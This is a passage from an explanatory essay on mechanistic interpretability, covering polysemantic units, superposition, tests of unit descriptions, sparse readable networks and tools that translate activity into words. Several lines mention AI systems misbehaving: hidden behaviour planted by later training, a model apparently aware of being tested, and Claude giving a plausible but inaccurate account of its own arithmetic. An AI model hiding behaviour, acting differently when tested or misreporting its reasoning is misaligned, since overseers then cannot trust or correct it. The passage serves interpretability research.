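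Tools can also make a unit look more complicated than it is. The tool that listed the *Titanic* unit's "unrelated jobs" analysed only the words before each point in a text, but the unit was often active because the next word was going to be "boat". Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit develops new uses from old ones during training. He watched a unit that responded to the letters "iy" start responding to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

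This explanation is appealing but could be too easy to apply, because people are good at finding connections between things after the fact. The claim that a unit's uses are related is harder to refute than the more specific claim that they share a V shape, which anyone can test with artificial images, as researchers did for curves. A useful control would be to give the judges invented units that combine two real ones at random and see how often they find a connection in those too.

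Units can have several meanings without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two units store two features. One feature activates both units, while the other activates the first and suppresses the second. Each unit then responds to both features, even though the network has as many units as features. Researchers who took units with mixed meanings as proof of superposition therefore drew that conclusion too quickly, and units with single meanings wouldn't prove that superposition is absent elsewhere in a model.

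### Predicting what a unit will do

A description of a unit is more convincing if people can use it to predict the unit's activity. In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at the AI company Goodfire published tests of such predictions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of units. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each unit they studied. Another model, given the description, could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

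The figure is close to perfect partly because random text is an easy comparison. Most random passages have nothing to do with the *Titanic*, so telling them apart from passages about it takes little precision. The figure also means less for units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active in 1 passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time in both directions. Among 100,000 passages, the judge will pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the unit, but also 4,995 that do not. Fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it picks out will activate the unit.

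The researchers also ran two harder tests. In the first, they removed a unit, which raised the model's loss, and then replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73 per cent of the increase in loss that such a replacement could reverse. In the second, they wrote new texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which they could hardly have done if the descriptions had been badly wrong.

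Tigges and colleagues claim that a unit's important activity falls into a few groups, each with a short description. Some units have several meanings, such as one that usually has to do with Colorado but is occasionally used for tornadoes.

A commenter asked which texts they had used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people need interpretability mostly for behaviour nobody has seen before. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, requests designed to get round a model's safety training, and new patterns the model must learn from the request itself. On such texts, a description should tell people more than they could guess by reading the request.

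### Judging units by what they contribute

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused on what a unit does once active rather than what activates it. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. Each unit adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its current activity. Shone and Dunlap translated these patterns into words and tested their hypotheses by switching units off or moving their output to other layers.

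One unit in a Llama model with 8 billion weights is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. In both cases the unit adds the token "John", which an automatic description of what activates the unit doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

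Whether the "John" unit has one job or two depends on whether we are asking what it contributes or when it is active. It makes one contribution, but a description of when it is active has to include both the software and the Bible. Much of the disagreement over whether units are clean comes from this difference. A complete description of the unit would cover both its inputs and its output, and the number of jobs would then hardly matter.

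Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these units represented something related to the fact, so the researchers conclude that the model spreads facts across many units in a form that people can still interpret.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applies single units to practical tasks. Units usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an investigator find hidden behaviour that further training had introduced. Single units are therefore useful for some purposes as well as readable, but trained tools are still needed.

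### How many units it takes

Knowing what single units do is only a start if a model needs many of them at once. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activities in the selected experts to zero increased loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took that increase as a limit and measured how many units each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within it.

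Larger models needed more units, but these made up a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

The original figure of 7.8 per cent also leaves out a group of units in Goodfire's model that is active for every token. With that group included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active units under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the units together, 12 per cent were enough.

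These measurements show how long an explanation might get. Even with a perfect description of every unit in the largest Gemma 3 model, accounting for its prediction of one token this closely would involve about 286,000 units. A narrower question may need far fewer, and researchers at Transluce found in 2025 that small groups of units can explain some behaviour faithfully. The measurements are also compatible with Cammarata's claim that most units have one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

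### Where superposition might remain

Both sides could also be right, each about a different part of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the hidden units that add to it. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, as in the example where three features cancelled out. Another is that saving space matters much more in the residual stream.

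The Llama model with the "John" unit illustrates that need. It has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden units each, about 459,000 in all, and every unit adds its result to a stream of 4,096 numbers. That is 112 units per number, so their contributions have to overlap even if each unit has only one meaning. A researcher who can interpret the units may still struggle to say what the stream contains at a given moment.

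Other specialists were less impressed by Cammarata's essay than many online readers, one of whom called it the most important AI paper of the year. *Media Monitor* lists the reactions that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

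Potts was reacting to the essay, and the tests that followed in November are better evidence than a hunch. Hilton's figure could hold even if 90 per cent of units had one main function. A person could know exactly what every transistor in the 6502 chip does, as engineers do, and still have no idea how Donkey Kong works.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to change the training so that the finished network is easier to understand. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then had only a few connections, so there were fewer paths to trace through the network.

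One of their tasks was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit they found, an early layer uses one unit to detect any quotation mark and another to tell single from double. A later attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the same mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything outside the circuit, but failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

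Another circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested, to determine how many closing brackets to write, by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. This suggests a weakness, since two brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one bracket in 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would make the model close too few brackets, and they did. Soares asked for this kind of evidence, a strange failure that people predicted before they saw it.

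Flint complained that networks are never scored during training on whether anyone could understand them. Forcing weights to zero comes close to adding such a score, and it works at a small scale. But OpenAI estimated that models trained this way need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with the same abilities, and nobody has trained a leading language model like this. Also, finding a circuit in a specially trained network doesn't show how an ordinary network does the same task.

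### Turning internal activity into words

Several tools from 2026 describe what a model is doing in something like plain language. Shone and Dunlap used one called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here show how a small change to each number in one layer would change the numbers further on. Averaging these tables over many positions in texts gives a fixed way to translate the layer's activity into the words it makes the model more likely to use.

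The average can be wrong for every position. If 99 positions have a slope of 1 and one has a slope of 101, the average is 2. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy slopes. Their improved version of the lens sorts patterns of activity into groups, calculates a table for each group, and gives little weight to the groups that translate badly. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning. But the need for a filter shows that the original lens sometimes produced words with no basis in what the model was doing, and a user who sees only the output can't always tell which words those are.

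Other tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. Anthropic has trained language models called Activation Oracles to answer questions about their own internal activity, and tested them in settings very unlike their training, such as finding bad behaviour that later training had introduced. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders check each description by rebuilding the pattern of activity from it. This check rules out descriptions that leave out too much, but it is worse at catching a false detail in a mostly accurate description, because the detail may make the rebuilt pattern only slightly less accurate.

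A model that writes fluent answers can also fill gaps with whatever is most plausible. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 was plausible enough that someone who knew only how people add would have accepted it. The same caution applies when one model describes another's activity. If a tool reports that a model is thinking about being tested, that report is a hypothesis until researchers remove the corresponding activity and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

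### From tested parts to a complete account

Explanations of how models handle sums and quotation marks are local. Each covers a specific task, identifies the parts of the model involved, and leads to predictions that researchers have tested by changing those parts. A complete account would have to do this for everything the model can do, and there are reasons to doubt that collecting more local explanations would be enough to produce one.

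Small errors can build up when descriptions replace more of a model. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a unit's activity with values predicted from a description, the rest of the model ran normally. Suppose replacing a whole layer with descriptions preserved the model's original answer 99 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, replacing all the layers of a 60-layer model would preserve the original answer only about 55 per cent of the time (0.99^60). Bushnaq raised this problem for autoencoders, because studying a circuit means inserting them at several layers at once.

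A complete account would also have to explain how a model selects what to use. The diagram for 36 + 59 begins after the model has attended to the two numbers, and it doesn't show how the model recognises that a request calls for addition. In a long conversation, the model makes thousands of such selections, each depending on earlier ones. And because people can type anything, the account would have to hold for requests unlike any researchers had tested.

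Nobody has fully explained any large language model. The Alignment Research Center has not yet fully explained even its network of 432 weights.
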